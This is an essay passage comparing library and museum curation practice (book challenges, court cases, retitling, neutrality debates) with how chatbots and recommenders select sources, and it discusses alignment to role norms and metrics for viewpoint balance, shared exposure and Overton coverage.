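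The people behind the challenges have also changed. ALA attributes 92% of the titles targeted in 2025 to pressure groups, officials, boards and administrators, and only 3% to parents. The Vermont Library Association's *Do Your Library's Book Challenge Policies Meet the Current Moment?* (2026) asks how ALA tells a pressure group from a parent influenced by one. Even so, boards and administrators alone account for 40% of the titles, and in many places they would hear an appeal.

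### Changing the description and keeping the record

A museum can sometimes answer an objection by changing how it describes an object. The Rijksmuseum retitled Simon Maris's portrait of a girl with a fan and kept the painting in its collection. The Rijksmuseum's *Terminology* explains that a group from several departments handles each change individually, consults curators and outside interest groups, and preserves every old title and description. According to an early estimate reported by Gant News, the museum expected to change about 350 titles in a collection of 1.1 million pieces.

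Critics accused the museum of political correctness and censorship. Their best argument, as The National presented it, was that the old titles are historical, so changing them alters the history of the work. Keeping the old titles on record answers much of this objection, although visitors in the gallery see only the label. The museum listed earlier titles on its interim label, explained that people now consider them derogatory, and promised to use a neutral title until researchers found the sitter's name.

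The archives also make it harder to say which title was original. In *From Young Woman with a Fan to Isabella*, Lambrechts cites a 1907 letter in which Maris offered a dealer a sketch "entitled Isabella", followed by a racial description in brackets. In 1908 a dealer exhibited the portrait, or another version of it, under a racial title. The museum now adds in its current entry, *Isabella*, that this may not have been the girl's real name, because models commonly used aliases.

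The Dutch National Museum of World Cultures took a more general approach. Its Words Matter project produced what Huang and Liem describe as a work-in-progress list of terms that museums once used and now consider derogatory, with accompanying essays. Staff can consult such a list for thousands of objects, but they still have to decide how it applies to each one.

A chatbot's developer could borrow both methods. If users object that an answer cites "a report" without saying who wrote it, the developer can have the chatbot say that a campaign group wrote it, and can keep a record of the earlier wording. A better description helps less when the report is false.

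### Who has legal authority in the United States

The Supreme Court last ruled on the removal of library books in *Island Trees v. Pico* (1982). A school board had removed works by Richard Wright, Kurt Vonnegut and others that it considered offensive. The students who sued won five to four, but no majority agreed on the constitutional reasoning. The leading opinion would bar a school from removing books to deny access to ideas it dislikes, but Publishers Weekly (2025) notes that a plurality opinion is not binding precedent.

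The most important recent case began in Llano County, Texas, where officials removed 17 books from the public library after complaints. The books included a history of the Ku Klux Klan, a sex-education book and seven humorous children's books such as *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*. The officials called the removals routine weeding, which means clearing out damaged, outdated or unused books. A federal judge found that they mainly wanted to prevent access to particular views and ordered the books returned.

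The full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reversed that order in *Little v. Llano County* (2025). Ten of the 17 judges held that readers cannot use a right to receive information to challenge what a library buys, keeps or removes. They argued that courts have no workable way to decide which reasons for removal are acceptable. Seven of the ten, less than a majority of the court, also concluded that a library's choice of books is the government's own speech, which would put it beyond any free-speech challenge.

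Education Week (2025) quotes an objection that only the Supreme Court can change *Pico*, which requires judges to ask why officials removed a book. The Supreme Court declined to hear *Little v. Llano County* on December 8, 2025 (SCOTUSblog). The Fifth Circuit's ruling therefore stands in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but the refusal did not make it national law. In Colorado, a federal judge ordered the Elizabeth School District to restore 19 books, and the district dropped its appeal in January 2026, three days before the hearing (Publishers Weekly, 2026). The appeals court there therefore did not decide whether it agreed with the Fifth Circuit.

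As a compromise during the lawsuit, the Llano library also kept the 17 books behind the counter and out of the catalogue, so readers could borrow them only if they already knew to ask. A search tool does something similar when it stores a page but never retrieves it.

All these cases concern public bodies. The First Amendment restricts the government, so a user who objects to a private company's chatbot would depend on the company's own procedure or on legislation.

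### Reviewing a source that a chatbot uses

Suppose a chatbot with a search tool tells people that their town's swimming pool loses $400,000 a year. It cites a report by a group that wants the pool closed. A user objects that the report leaves out the pool's income from school lessons.

The company must decide what item it is reviewing. The report is the closest equivalent to a library book. Correcting one answer would not help the next user, and excluding the group's whole website would go far beyond the complaint. Reviewers would also need saved copies of answers that cite the report, because the chatbot may word its answer differently later.

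During the review, the report stays in the search index and the chatbot can go on citing it. The company should not add a "disputed" warning yet, since anyone could then discredit a source by complaining. It could list open reviews on a separate page. But the library rule is based on the assumption that a few more weeks on the shelf will do little harm. The company would need an emergency power to suspend a page that gives a dangerous drug dose, with a short deadline so that the suspension doesn't become permanent by neglect.

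A panel of five might include two librarians, an accountant and two members of the public, none of whom worked on the product. They read the whole report and a sample of the answers, then apply the company's published criteria for sources. Suppose they find that the income is indeed missing but the other figures match the council's accounts. Three members vote to keep the report if the chatbot names the group and cites the accounts next to it, and the other two vote to remove it.

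The company then publishes the objection, the criteria, the decision and both sets of reasons, but not the user's name or conversation. The user and the campaign group can both appeal. If the model was also trained on the report, removing the report from the index would not undo that training, so reviewers should also test answers with the search tool switched off.

Social media platforms already offer appeals with some of these features. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest platforms to give reasons when they remove or demote a user's post, and to accept complaints for at least six months. Someone who reported a post as illegal can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Platforms cannot leave decisions on these complaints to software alone. A certified outside body can then consider the dispute, normally within 90 days, but its decision does not bind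 the platform.

Meta's Oversight Board chooses a small number of decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts to review, and publishes the reasons for its rulings. Meta must follow the ruling on each post unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's wider recommendations. Neither system has the library's rule on availability, so a platform may take down a post first and hear the appeal later. Both also deal with posts by users, who know when a platform has acted against them. By contrast, the campaign group in the example might never learn of the objection unless the chatbot's developer told it.

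### Volume and precedent

Careful review takes a lot of work. Sheila Michaels, a school librarian in Missouri, told the Post that each of 15 challenged books took her about 20 hours. If five people each spent that long on an item, one review would take 100 hours. At that rate, a chatbot whose users made 10,000 objections a month would need a million hours of review a month, or more than 6,000 full-time reviewers.

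Libraries try to control the number of requests. *Formal Reconsideration* suggests limits such as one item per person per month. A few people can account for much of the work, as the Washington Post's *Just 11 people filed most U.S. school book challenges last year* (2023) showed in its study of 153 districts. Limits work less well online, where one person can open several accounts. ALA warns that people may go around the formal procedure if the rules on who may file are too narrow.

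Another answer is to treat decided cases as precedents. Once a panel has ruled on the pool report, staff or software could apply the ruling to later objections that raise the same point. How much work this saves depends on how often objections repeat. ALA's 2025 count of 8,596 targeted titles covered 4,235 different works, so about half the entries were repeats. The proportion was similar in the Post's data, with 872 challenges to 444 books. In Oregon, the 68 items included 66 different titles, so precedent would have saved almost no work.

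Halving the work would still leave half a million hours of review a month for the imaginary chatbot. Objections to its sources might cluster much more, because many users receive answers based on the same few pages. If the 10,000 objections concerned 200 sources and each source needed one review, the total would fall to 20,000 hours, or about 125 full-time reviewers. A large company could manage that, but the estimate depends on a degree of clustering that I have assumed.

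A ruling on a source should set a precedent only for the kind of question it addressed. A book that suits a high school may not suit a primary school, and the pool report may be a good source on what campaigners believe but a poor one on the pool's finances. The ruling should also expire, much as ALA lets a library set how long a decision stands before anyone can challenge the same item again.

Utah's rule on banning school books shows how precedent can spread a mistake. According to PEN America, a book can go on a statewide list once three school districts, or two districts and five charter schools, have banned it as "objectionable content". All 41 districts must then remove it, even if their own committees would have kept it. Decisions to keep a book don't count toward the threshold. The list had eighteen titles when PEN America reported.

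A shared rule also doesn't guarantee consistent rulings. In the Llano case, two judges on a Fifth Circuit panel agreed that libraries could remove books for reasons such as inaccuracy or vulgarity, but one found all 17 removals improper and the other found nine of them proper. When the full court later heard the case, it overruled its own 1995 precedent on school libraries. A chatbot's developer could let software match routine objections to earlier rulings, but people would still have to decide new questions and recheck a random sample of the matches.

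## Arguments for and against giving an AI system a curator's duties

Librarians accept professional duties when they take the job. A chatbot's developer has made no such promise, so anyone who wants to apply the curators' codes to AI must explain why a system should do anything except give users what they prefer. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should follow role norms, which are standards attached to a social role, such as librarian or assistant, as distinct from the wishes of the person served. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

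1. People's preferences come from their values and reasons.
2. Preferences may be incomplete, so that a person neither ranks one of two options higher nor considers them equal.
3. Some preferences are unacceptable, and others are a poor guide to what is good for the person who has them.
4. Preferences are therefore only evidence about how a system should behave. The target should be a standard suited to the system's role.
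5. The people whom the system affects should negotiate that standard.

### Why preferences may be the wrong target

A preference records only that someone ranks one option above another, so preference training doesn't capture the reason. A reader who picks a short answer about the town's swimming pool over a longer one may like brevity, or she may trust the council accounts that the short answer happens to cite. The system can therefore learn to give her short answers to other questions when she wanted well-sourced ones. More comparisons would help to separate the reasons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see merit in a reward function that combines scores for several values, but they object that any such total assumes people can always trade one value against another.

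Someone choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom might rank neither first without considering them equal. If they were equal, a small improvement to one, such as a slightly better flat, would settle the choice, but it may not. A reward model cannot represent options that are unranked but not equal, because it gives each option a single number, so one must score higher unless they tie. But the American Library Association's selection criteria have no fixed weights, so they leave a thriller and a history of swimming pools unranked.

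Some decision theorists reply that incomplete preferences are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Suppose Ann owns a good atlas and cannot rank a novel against either that atlas or a damaged copy of it. She might swap the good atlas for the novel, then the novel for the damaged atlas, and end up with a worse atlas than she started with. Drawing on work by Thornley and Petersen, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that people can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Under this rule, Ann would refuse the damaged atlas because she had already given up the good one.

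The third premise is that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, even in oppressive or addictive surroundings. If a feed has shown someone insults about the council for a year, it has partly created her taste for them, so that taste is weak evidence that the feed serves her well. But libraries and schools shape tastes too, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues concede that there is no obvious way to separate legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones.

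Moving from preferences to role norms might require less change than it seems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the labelers in preference training mostly judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they would enjoy. Developers are therefore already training models on standards, which the models learn partly from the labelers' choices. A developer could put a curator's standard into the labelers' instructions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that a single reward number works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or doing maths homework, where people readily trade one value against another.

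The last premise rejects the idea of adding up everyone's preferences. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports adding them up. If each person and the AI system satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

But those axioms include complete preferences, so anyone who accepts the second premise can reject the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also doesn't specify the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have the affected groups agree on rules, which might include vetoes. For example, most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but the rules could let the copyright holders refuse.

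Since people may never agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following rules that people *would* agree to, or letting each group run its own system if doing so hardly affects anyone else. The first suggestion is weak when a company decides what people would agree to, since it may assume that everyone shares its views. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also expect people to agree on principles more easily than on a ranking of all possible outcomes. That is plausible, though American librarians have shared a principle of balance since 1939 and still argue about what it requires.

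### What a curator's role would add

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly discuss the role of an assistant. A good assistant stays uncertain about what the user wants, leaves hard choices to the user and refuses to harm other people. A curator also has duties to people outside the conversation, such as authors whose work might go unseen and communities the collection describes. To extend the argument to these duties, we would need to show that the system does a curator's job and that the people affected would accept a curator's standards for it.

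A chatbot does a curator's job when someone asks whether the town should close its pool, but not when someone asks it to correct a spreadsheet formula, so the duties should attach to certain tasks instead of to the whole product. Acceptance of these duties is harder to establish, because librarians and museum staff adopted their codes for their own professions. Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standard, a developer could not copy ALA's rules without consulting users, publishers and others with a stake in them. The codes would also need more detail. Cox (2025), in *Ethics Case Studies of Artificial Intelligence for Library and Information Professionals*, observes that professional codes state shared values abstractly and do not directly explain how to respond to problems with AI.

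Even "act like a librarian" is ambiguous. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (Coghlan, Chia and colleagues, 2025) describes four roles that a search engine could play, modelled on an older classification of doctors' relationships with patients. A Customer Servant returns results for exactly what the user typed. A Librarian works out what the user meant and supplies it without judgement. A Journalist adds facts and some balance, and a Teacher promotes what is correct and edifying and may hide the rest. If someone asks about war crimes by one side in a conflict, the Librarian finds material on those crimes, while the Journalist might add crimes by the other side.

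Under this scheme, most of the balance that library codes call for falls to the Journalist. Coghlan and colleagues acknowledge that real librarians also decide what enters the library, but leave that out of their model. Their Librarian resembles a reference librarian, who helps with requests, whereas ALA's selection policies mostly guide the people who build the collection. A library can separate these jobs, but a chatbot with a search tool does both in the same answer, so its developer has to decide which duty takes priority when they conflict.

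### The defence of preferences

The main argument for following preferences is autonomy, people's ability to run their lives by their own values. A reader usually knows more than a software company about why she wants something. A system can follow her preferences without taking every request literally. Coghlan and colleagues note that "closest vaccine centre" and "open covid clinic" can express the same need, so guessing the intention may respect the user more than matching the words. But someone who asks for conspiracy theories may be planning to debunk them, and a system that ranks such material lower gets in the way.

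Coghlan and colleagues use John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows restrictions on liberty only to prevent substantial harm to others, to test how far a search engine may interfere. The principle could justify demoting false claims about a contagious disease during a pandemic, but not hiding bad history books to improve the reader's mind. Many curation norms need no such justification because they involve adding something. For example, a chatbot can answer the question and then mention the main opposing view in one more sentence. Replacing the answer with a lecture on critical thinking is much harder to defend. In a ranked list, however, promoting one item always pushes another down, so even additions have some downside for the user.

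HxLibraries' *A librarian, a priest, and a prison warden walk into a bar* makes a similar complaint about librarians. It criticises "soulcraft", its term for library work that deliberately shapes readers' values and beliefs. A chatbot with the same aim would be more worrying, since it can adapt its arguments to each person and keep making them for months.

But following preferences can shape people's values too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a user whose values are V and an assistant whose record of them is M. At each step, the assistant changes the user's values by α(M − V), where α is the strength of its influence. The record moves only part of the way towards the user's current values, so the assistant pulls the user back towards values they held earlier.

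Suppose a user starts at 0 on some scale, and her circumstances change to favour a value of 1. She learns from experience, closing 20% of the remaining gap at each step. Without the assistant, she reaches 0.49 after three steps. If the assistant also pulls her 30% of the way towards its record at each step, while the record moves 10% of the way towards her, she reaches only 0.36. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out friends and random changes, which the full model includes. Because the pull is assumed rather than measured, the model illustrates a risk but doesn't show how large it is for real assistants.

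Somebody also has to choose the role, and at present the developer usually does. Preference training doesn't avoid this, because the developer still chooses the labelers and writes their instructions. If the developer publishes the role, outsiders can at least dispute it. Users could also choose for themselves, perhaps by switching between a mode that only finds things and one that adds context. That would answer much of the complaint about paternalism, but it wouldn't help an author whose work the user never sees, or anyone harmed by what the user comes to believe.

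### Museum practice and the neutrality debate

Huang and Liem draw three lessons for AI from museums. The first is to practise cultural humility instead of claiming neutrality. Cultural humility is the ability to recognise how your background affects your work and to find ways of dealing with it. A museum would present its exhibition as one perspective on a subject, and a developer would document a dataset the same way. They cite an anthropologist who spent three years observing a project to build an AI tool for people with migraine. The designers' decisions carried hidden assumptions, although the designers thought they could not build their own values into such a tool. Huang and Liem think a team that claims to be neutral loses the chance to find such assumptions.

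The second lesson is to suit the interpretation to the situation. The New-York Historical Society hung a painting of a horse-carriage driver beside two texts, one from a curator about the painter and the history of carriage tours, and one from a Central Park driver about what the work was like in spring. Huang and Liem warn that an AI system could lose this distinction by putting both descriptions into one list of tags. They suggest storing parallel descriptions with their sources. A chatbot could then attribute one account of the swimming pool to the council's accountants and another to people who swim there.

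The third is community participation. Museum Rotterdam wanted to collect a minivan that a Bulgarian man named Kamen used to carry people between Bulgaria and the Netherlands. He still needed it, so the museum gave it a catalogue number and let him keep driving it. A committee of residents has since set its own criteria and helped build a collection of a hundred examples of living heritage, one of which is the city's mayor. For AI, community participation would mean giving communities some control over what a system includes. Paying people to apply labels that somebody else chose would not give them that control.

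The results of participatory collecting depend heavily on who takes part. In the first year of a collecting project in Birmingham, England, most participants already had some involvement in heritage. When staff went to neighbourhood venues and events in the second year, more contentious objects connected with race and religion emerged. Huang and Liem's cases show that participatory collecting can bring in things a curator would probably have missed, but Huang and Liem do not compare the resulting collections with those chosen by curators alone. A city museum can also consult its residents much more easily than a global chatbot can consult its users.

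Many librarians would resist giving up neutrality. The conservative writer Stanley Kurtz wanted libraries to be a "neutral sphere above the fray", to which Publishers Weekly's *Once More for Those in the Back* (2022) replied that libraries have never been neutral. Litwin Books' *Robert Jensen on library neutrality* reproduces Jensen's broader 2004 argument that nobody has a neutral position, so all professionals should state and defend their values.

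Defenders of neutrality often mean something narrower by the word. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Libraries and the Contested Terrain of Neutrality* (2022) quotes the librarian James LaRue, who defines neutrality as refusing to deny people a shared resource because of how they think. American Libraries' *Are Libraries Neutral?* likewise begins with the principle of equal service, that librarians should not favour readers who agree with them. In Simmons University's *Can libraries be neutral?*, a librarian with 40 years' experience calls neutrality the necessary starting point for intellectual freedom and rejects the idea that it means doing nothing.

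*Revisiting Libraries and the Contested Terrain of Neutrality* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2024) argues that libraries rightly take sides on access and privacy but should not show bias on many other questions, such as which political candidate to support. Both sides could accept much of this position. Some of the confusion about neutrality is old. In *Clarifying Intellectual Freedom, Neutrality, and Professional Expertise to Better Defend Libraries*, Jaeger and Jennings-Roche (2025) trace the ideal to the Library Bill of Rights of 1939 and criticize the profession for defining some of its new ideals poorly.

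Equal service is a workable standard for a chatbot. A tester could ask the same factual question as a conservative and as a socialist, then check whether the answers are equally accurate and complete. Neutral selection is much harder to define because, as Asheim saw, every selection favours some books. The main disagreement is over whether selectors should correct for past exclusion. Huang and Liem think they should. A defender of neutrality can reply that asking selectors to be humble places no firm limit on them, since they might admit to having a perspective and then promote it. That is a good reason to keep some rules against taking sides, even if no selection can be fully neutral.

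### A collection and a single answer

Most library norms assume that readers will choose from what the library offers. A chatbot may instead give one answer, and people have long argued about whether it should. *Rethinking Search* (2021), by Metzler, Tay and colleagues at Google, argued that people with a question would rather consult an expert than receive a list of documents. It called the language models of the time "dilettantes" that could not point to supporting documents, so it proposed combining them with methods from search engines.

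Shah and Bender (2022), in *Situating Search*, opposed this on technical and conceptual grounds. They argued that language models do not reason and that nothing would reliably connect a generated answer to the page it cited. This part of their case is weaker now. Models can work through difficult problems, and *Web search in Latin America* (2026) describes how they turn a user's question into several searches and write an answer from the results. Citations can still be wrong, but readers can check them by opening the cited page.

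The conceptual objections have held up better. Suppose a tenant asks who can help her avoid eviction. A list of sources shows her that they range from local government and religious and secular charities to predatory companies, which a paragraph blending them may hide. Shah and Bender also worry that a direct answer sounds final. In 2021, Google answered the question "What is the ugliest language in India?" with Kannada, which tens of millions of people speak, when it should have challenged the question. People who never compare sources also get less practice at judging them.

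Another of Shah and Bender's examples now partly weakens their case. Someone in the United States looking for a 24-hour advice nurse may not realise that the right number depends on her insurance. *Preserving context and user intent in the future of web search* (University of Washington, 2022) recounts how a friend of Bender's waited on hold for a nurse who could not help. A human specialist would have asked about insurance first, and a list of links might have shown the different plans. Shah and Bender thought a chatbot would need "science-fiction level advances" to replace the specialist, but current chatbots can also ask about insurance.

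Lists have weaknesses too. Coghlan and colleagues report that searchers focus mostly on the top result and that few look past the six or seven visible on a desktop screen. A reader who opens only the first link may learn about fewer views than one who reads a good summary. *Panmodal Information Interaction* (2024) describes chat and search as complementary, but notes that direct answers remove human control over how they are generated. Shah and Bender themselves accept dialogue for simple lookups and want several tools with clear ways to move between them. Their argument is strongest against a chatbot that replaces every other way of reaching the sources.

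The norm of balance therefore applies differently to an answer than to a collection. A 150-word answer that gave eight views equal space would have about 19 words for each. The duty to include many views fits the index and the list of sources behind the answer. Inside the answer, a better standard is due weight, giving each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. Shah and Bender similarly warn against presenting "both sides" without showing how widely supported each one is. The norm of provenance is stronger for an answer, because chatbot users are less likely to click on links or even see which sources informed the reply, as *Web search in Latin America* notes.

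### How far the comparison holds elsewhere

Everyone at an exhibition sees the same objects and labels, so any visitor can object to something the others have also seen. In a personalised feed, a reader cannot easily tell what the system has withheld from her and shown to somebody else. Cox lists this narrowing of what a reader sees among the ways AI can limit access to information. To check for balance, the developer would therefore have to look at what each person sees over time, as well as at the index. For some uses, Huang and Liem's comparison suggests keeping the selection fixed and personalising the explanation. A chatbot could use the same sources on the pool's finances for a child and an accountant, and change only the wording. A music service could not work this way, since its users want different songs.

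A library may turn down a sound book because it has no room, but one more page takes up almost no space in a search index. This removes the main practical excuse for leaving out a lawful, relevant source altogether. The main limit is now readers' attention, so the selection criteria matter most for the first screen of results or the first few sentences of an answer.

A library is also one of many. If three libraries chose books independently and each had a 20% chance of overlooking a good one, the chance that all three would overlook it would be 0.8%, compared with 20% for a single source. In practice, librarians read many of the same reviews, so their mistakes overlap more than this, and a small town may have only one library. Even so, when a few models serve very many people, balance matters more, and there is less reason to let each institution follow its own mission. An archive can devote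 itself to the lives of women because other archives collect other things, but a dominant general-purpose chatbot could not reasonably neglect every other subject.

This concentration also counts against the Teacher role, which Coghlan and colleagues expect chatbots to drift towards. A teacher with eccentric views misleads one class, and a colleague may correct the error the next year, but a model used by hundreds of millions of people could spread the same error much further. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer many systems with different standards, partly to avoid a "tyranny of creator values". Separate products would not provide that variety if they relied on the same model and the same few sources.

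Finally, a public librarian answers to a board, so residents can find out who made a decision and vote against them. Boards do not always protect readers, and in Llano County it was officials who removed the books. A private developer answers mainly to its owners and to the law. Coghlan and colleagues see a risk in leaving such influence to profit-seeking companies, and a different risk in state-run search engines, which a government could use for political ends. Shah and Bender favor modern public information systems and point out that societies have often run such systems as public goods.

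The lack of a board weakens the case for norms that rely on the selector's discretion, such as deciding what equity requires on a disputed subject, and strengthens the case for norms that let outsiders check decisions, such as publishing criteria, naming sources and hearing appeals. A developer could adopt the second kind before deciding how much balance is right. Broader duties would need an outside body that could overrule the company. Coghlan and colleagues leave open when a company or a government could legitimately take on each of their four roles.

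## Measuring balance, shared exposure and provenance

A person can judge whether one answer is fair to both sides, but a chatbot may give millions of answers a day. A developer who wants to apply a curator's norm at that scale needs a program that gives each answer or page of a feed a numerical score. Scoring balance requires four decisions that the library codes leave open: which views on a question to list, how to tell which view a passage expresses, what mix of views is ideal, and what formula to use for the distance between that mix and the actual one.

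Engineers have usually measured how much the items in a list differ from one another, which is simpler. As with X's re-ranking rules, a page can score well on this measure while presenting only one viewpoint on the town's swimming pool.

### Distance from a chosen mix

*Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five measures for news, based on theories of democracy. Calibration is how closely the recommendations match a user's past reading, and fragmentation is how much different users' lists diverge. Activation is the strength of emotion in the articles. Representation concerns the mix of political viewpoints, and alternative voices concerns the presence of people from minority groups. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, rewrote all five as a distance between two mixes:

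D(P, Q) = √[H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)]

Q is the mix of views in the recommendations, P is the reference mix, and M is the average of the two. H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how evenly a mix is spread across views. It is 0 when one view makes up the whole mix and 1 when two views make up half each. The distance D is the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with no view in common.

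Suppose 90% of reliable sources say the pool needs a new roof and 10% say a repair would do. A chatbot gives each view half of its answer. The distance from an equal mix is 0, a perfect score. For the distance from a due-weight mix of 90/10, M is 70/30 and the result is √(0.881 − 0.234 − 0.5), or 0.38. The table gives results for other answers.

| Space for new roof / repair | Distance from an equal mix | Distance from a due-weight mix |
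|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 70/30 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| 90/10 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

Using the same formula, the 50/50 answer scores best of the four against one reference and worst against the other. In the last column, leaving out the repair view scores about the same as giving it three times its due weight, but most librarians would consider the omission much worse, since their codes forbid excluding a view but allow unequal amounts.

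Vrijenhoek and colleagues tie the choice of reference to different ideas of what news is for. A deliberative outlet, which aims to host a debate, should give viewpoints equal space. A participatory outlet, which aims to prepare people to act as citizens, should reflect the existing mix. A critical outlet, which aims to challenge the status quo, should invert that mix. If inverting means swapping the proportions to 10/90, the 50/50 answer is again 0.38 away from the reference and the 90/10 answer is 0.73 away. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that the scores have no inherent interpretation as "good" or "bad".

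The measure often compares recommendations with the pool of available articles instead of an ideal mix. *D-RDW* (2025), which describes a news recommender designed for diversity, aims for *large* distances from its pool because the articles in it are unevenly split between parties. But the distance doesn't show whether a page is more or less balanced than the pool. If 70% of the articles favour a new roof, an evenly split page is 0.17 from the pool and a 90/10 page is 0.22 from it. A system that only maximised the distance would choose the more one-sided page. *D-RDW* also uses explicit targets for the mix, which is safer.

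Position matters too, because readers often stop near the top of a list. *RADio* therefore weights each item by one divided by its rank. If a page has two articles in favor of a new roof followed by two in favor of a repair, the weights are 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼. The new roof then has 72% of the weighted exposure instead of 50%, and the distance from an equal mix rises from 0 to 0.19.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested the measures on data from MSN News in 2019. They compared four recommenders trained to predict clicks with one that chose popular articles and one that chose at random. For representation, the random recommender's distance from the pool was 0.26, while the others' distances were between 0.12 and 0.14. A critical outlet wants a large distance, so the random recommender technically suited it best, though Vrijenhoek and colleagues call this conclusion "moot". The measure treats accidental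 and deliberate differences from the pool alike.

The labels were also crude. The program identified viewpoints by looking for political actors in an article, so a piece attacking a party could count as representing it. It treated anyone without a Wikipedia page as a minority voice, which would include the treasurer of a local swimming club but not a famous civil rights leader. Today's language models could label viewpoints much better than the tools of 2022. But the formula would still treat any two different views as equally far apart, so replacing "close the pool now" with "close it next year" would change the score as much as replacing it with "never close it".

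### Exposure that everyone shares

A feed could give every reader a balanced page while showing them almost no items in common. Public service broadcasters such as the BBC have traditionally tried to reach the whole population and give it some shared experiences. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023) proposes that systems recommending music, films and books should take on some of this role. It draws on three principles of public service media: universality, diversity and cultural citizenship, which includes people's right to see their own culture represented with dignity.

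Under the proposal, human editors choose categories that deserve more attention, such as films by women or films from West Africa. The editors should draw on the knowledge of people who care about the field and remain answerable to them. Commonality then measures whether *every* user becomes familiar with a category. For a category g and m users, the formula is:

C(g) = F₁ × F₂ × … × Fₘ

Each F estimates one user's familiarity with the category as the share of its items the user is likely to see before they stop scrolling. If a category has ten films and a user sees two of them, F is 0.2. Since nobody knows exactly where a user will stop, the full calculation averages over possible stopping points. The chance of stopping at position k is (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹, where a higher γ means a more patient user.

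Multiplication distinguishes commonality from an ordinary average. The table below shows three systems with five users each. The last column gives the fifth root of commonality, to return it to the scale of one user's familiarity.

| System | Familiarity of the five users | Average | Commonality | Fifth root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on one user | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Nearly concentrated | 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.0000000096 | 0.025 |
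| Evenly spread | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.00032 | 0.2 |

An average lets the one enthusiast in the first system make up for four people who see nothing, whereas a product gives that system a score of zero. For any fixed average, the product is highest when everyone has the same exposure. The product becomes tiny with thousands of users, so Ferraro and colleagues use its logarithm, which ranks systems in the same order.

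They also ask whether commonality conflicts with giving people what they like. *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (Ferraro, Diaz and colleagues, 2022) tested about twenty film recommenders and found that the more accurate ones tended to have lower commonality. The rank correlation was −0.45, on a scale from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. But the 2023 study, which combined the categories differently, found −0.21 for films, 0.07 for books and 0.45 for music. Among existing music recommenders, then, the more accurate ones tended to have higher commonality. There may therefore be no general conflict between commonality and accuracy.

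The 2023 study also mixed promoted items into personalised film lists. At each position, the program used a fixed probability to choose whether the next item came from the user's ranking or from the promoted categories. More promotion raised commonality and gradually lowered accuracy, so a service could choose how much accuracy to give up.

It is less clear how much the new measure adds. Its rankings of systems were fairly similar to those from an existing measure of how different the items in a list are, with correlations of 0.73 for films, 0.78 for books and 0.85 for music. No editors took part in the tests. The researchers picked the categories themselves and assumed that all users start with the same knowledge and look at only one list. A high score would show only that people had probably come across the same films, not that they had watched them or knew that others had come across them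 too.

### Covering the range of views

The Overton window is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable. An AI system shows Overton pluralism when its answer represents a range of views that real people hold. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish this from distributional pluralism, in which a system gives different responses as often as people in a population would. If residents split 50, 30 and 20% between three policies on car-free streets, an Overton answer must include all three, while a distributional model, asked many times, should favour each policy in those proportions.

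OP-Bench, one test of Overton coverage, has 60 questions with opinions that people wrote in their own words, grouped into clusters. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives its formula, which amounts to:

coverage = clusters that the answer represents ÷ all clusters

An AI judge rates how well the answer represents each person's view. A cluster counts as covered if its average rating reaches a threshold. Suppose opinions about the pool fall into four clusters: close it, keep it, hand it to a charity, and open it only in summer. With a threshold of 4 out of 5 and average ratings of 4.4, 4.1, 3.2 and 2.0, the answer covers two of the four clusters and scores 0.5.

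The result depends heavily on the judge's instructions. The original prompt tells the judge to decide whether a person would feel that the *entire* answer represents their view. Someone who wants to keep the pool might say no to an answer that explains their case well and then explains the case for closing the pool. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* therefore tells the judge to check whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. This is fairer to answers that present several views, but an answer may now pass with a single sentence on each. The paper treats the new version as an adjusted setting, not a replacement for the original benchmark.

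Every cluster counts equally, whatever its size. Suppose 60% of people want to close the pool, 25% want to keep it, 10% prefer the charity and 5% prefer summer opening. An answer that covers the first two clusters scores 0.5, but it represents the views of 85% of people. Weighting the clusters by size would bring coverage closer to due weight, but popular support can differ greatly from support in reliable sources on a technical question such as whether the roof is safe.

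Coverage alone also doesn't penalize invented views. Wu and Bodhwani want evidence that the perspectives are valid as well. A simple measure of validity is the share of the answer's views that belong to the reference set. If the chatbot gives all four real positions and makes up two more, its coverage is 1 but its validity is 4/6, or 0.67.

Someone must still decide whose views make up the set. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes a benchmark, PluralEval, that extracts opinions from natural crowd discussions and groups them. The opinions are real, but they come only from people who joined the discussions, so an answer loses no points for omitting a position that no participant expressed. Librarians have the same problem with needs that patrons don't express.

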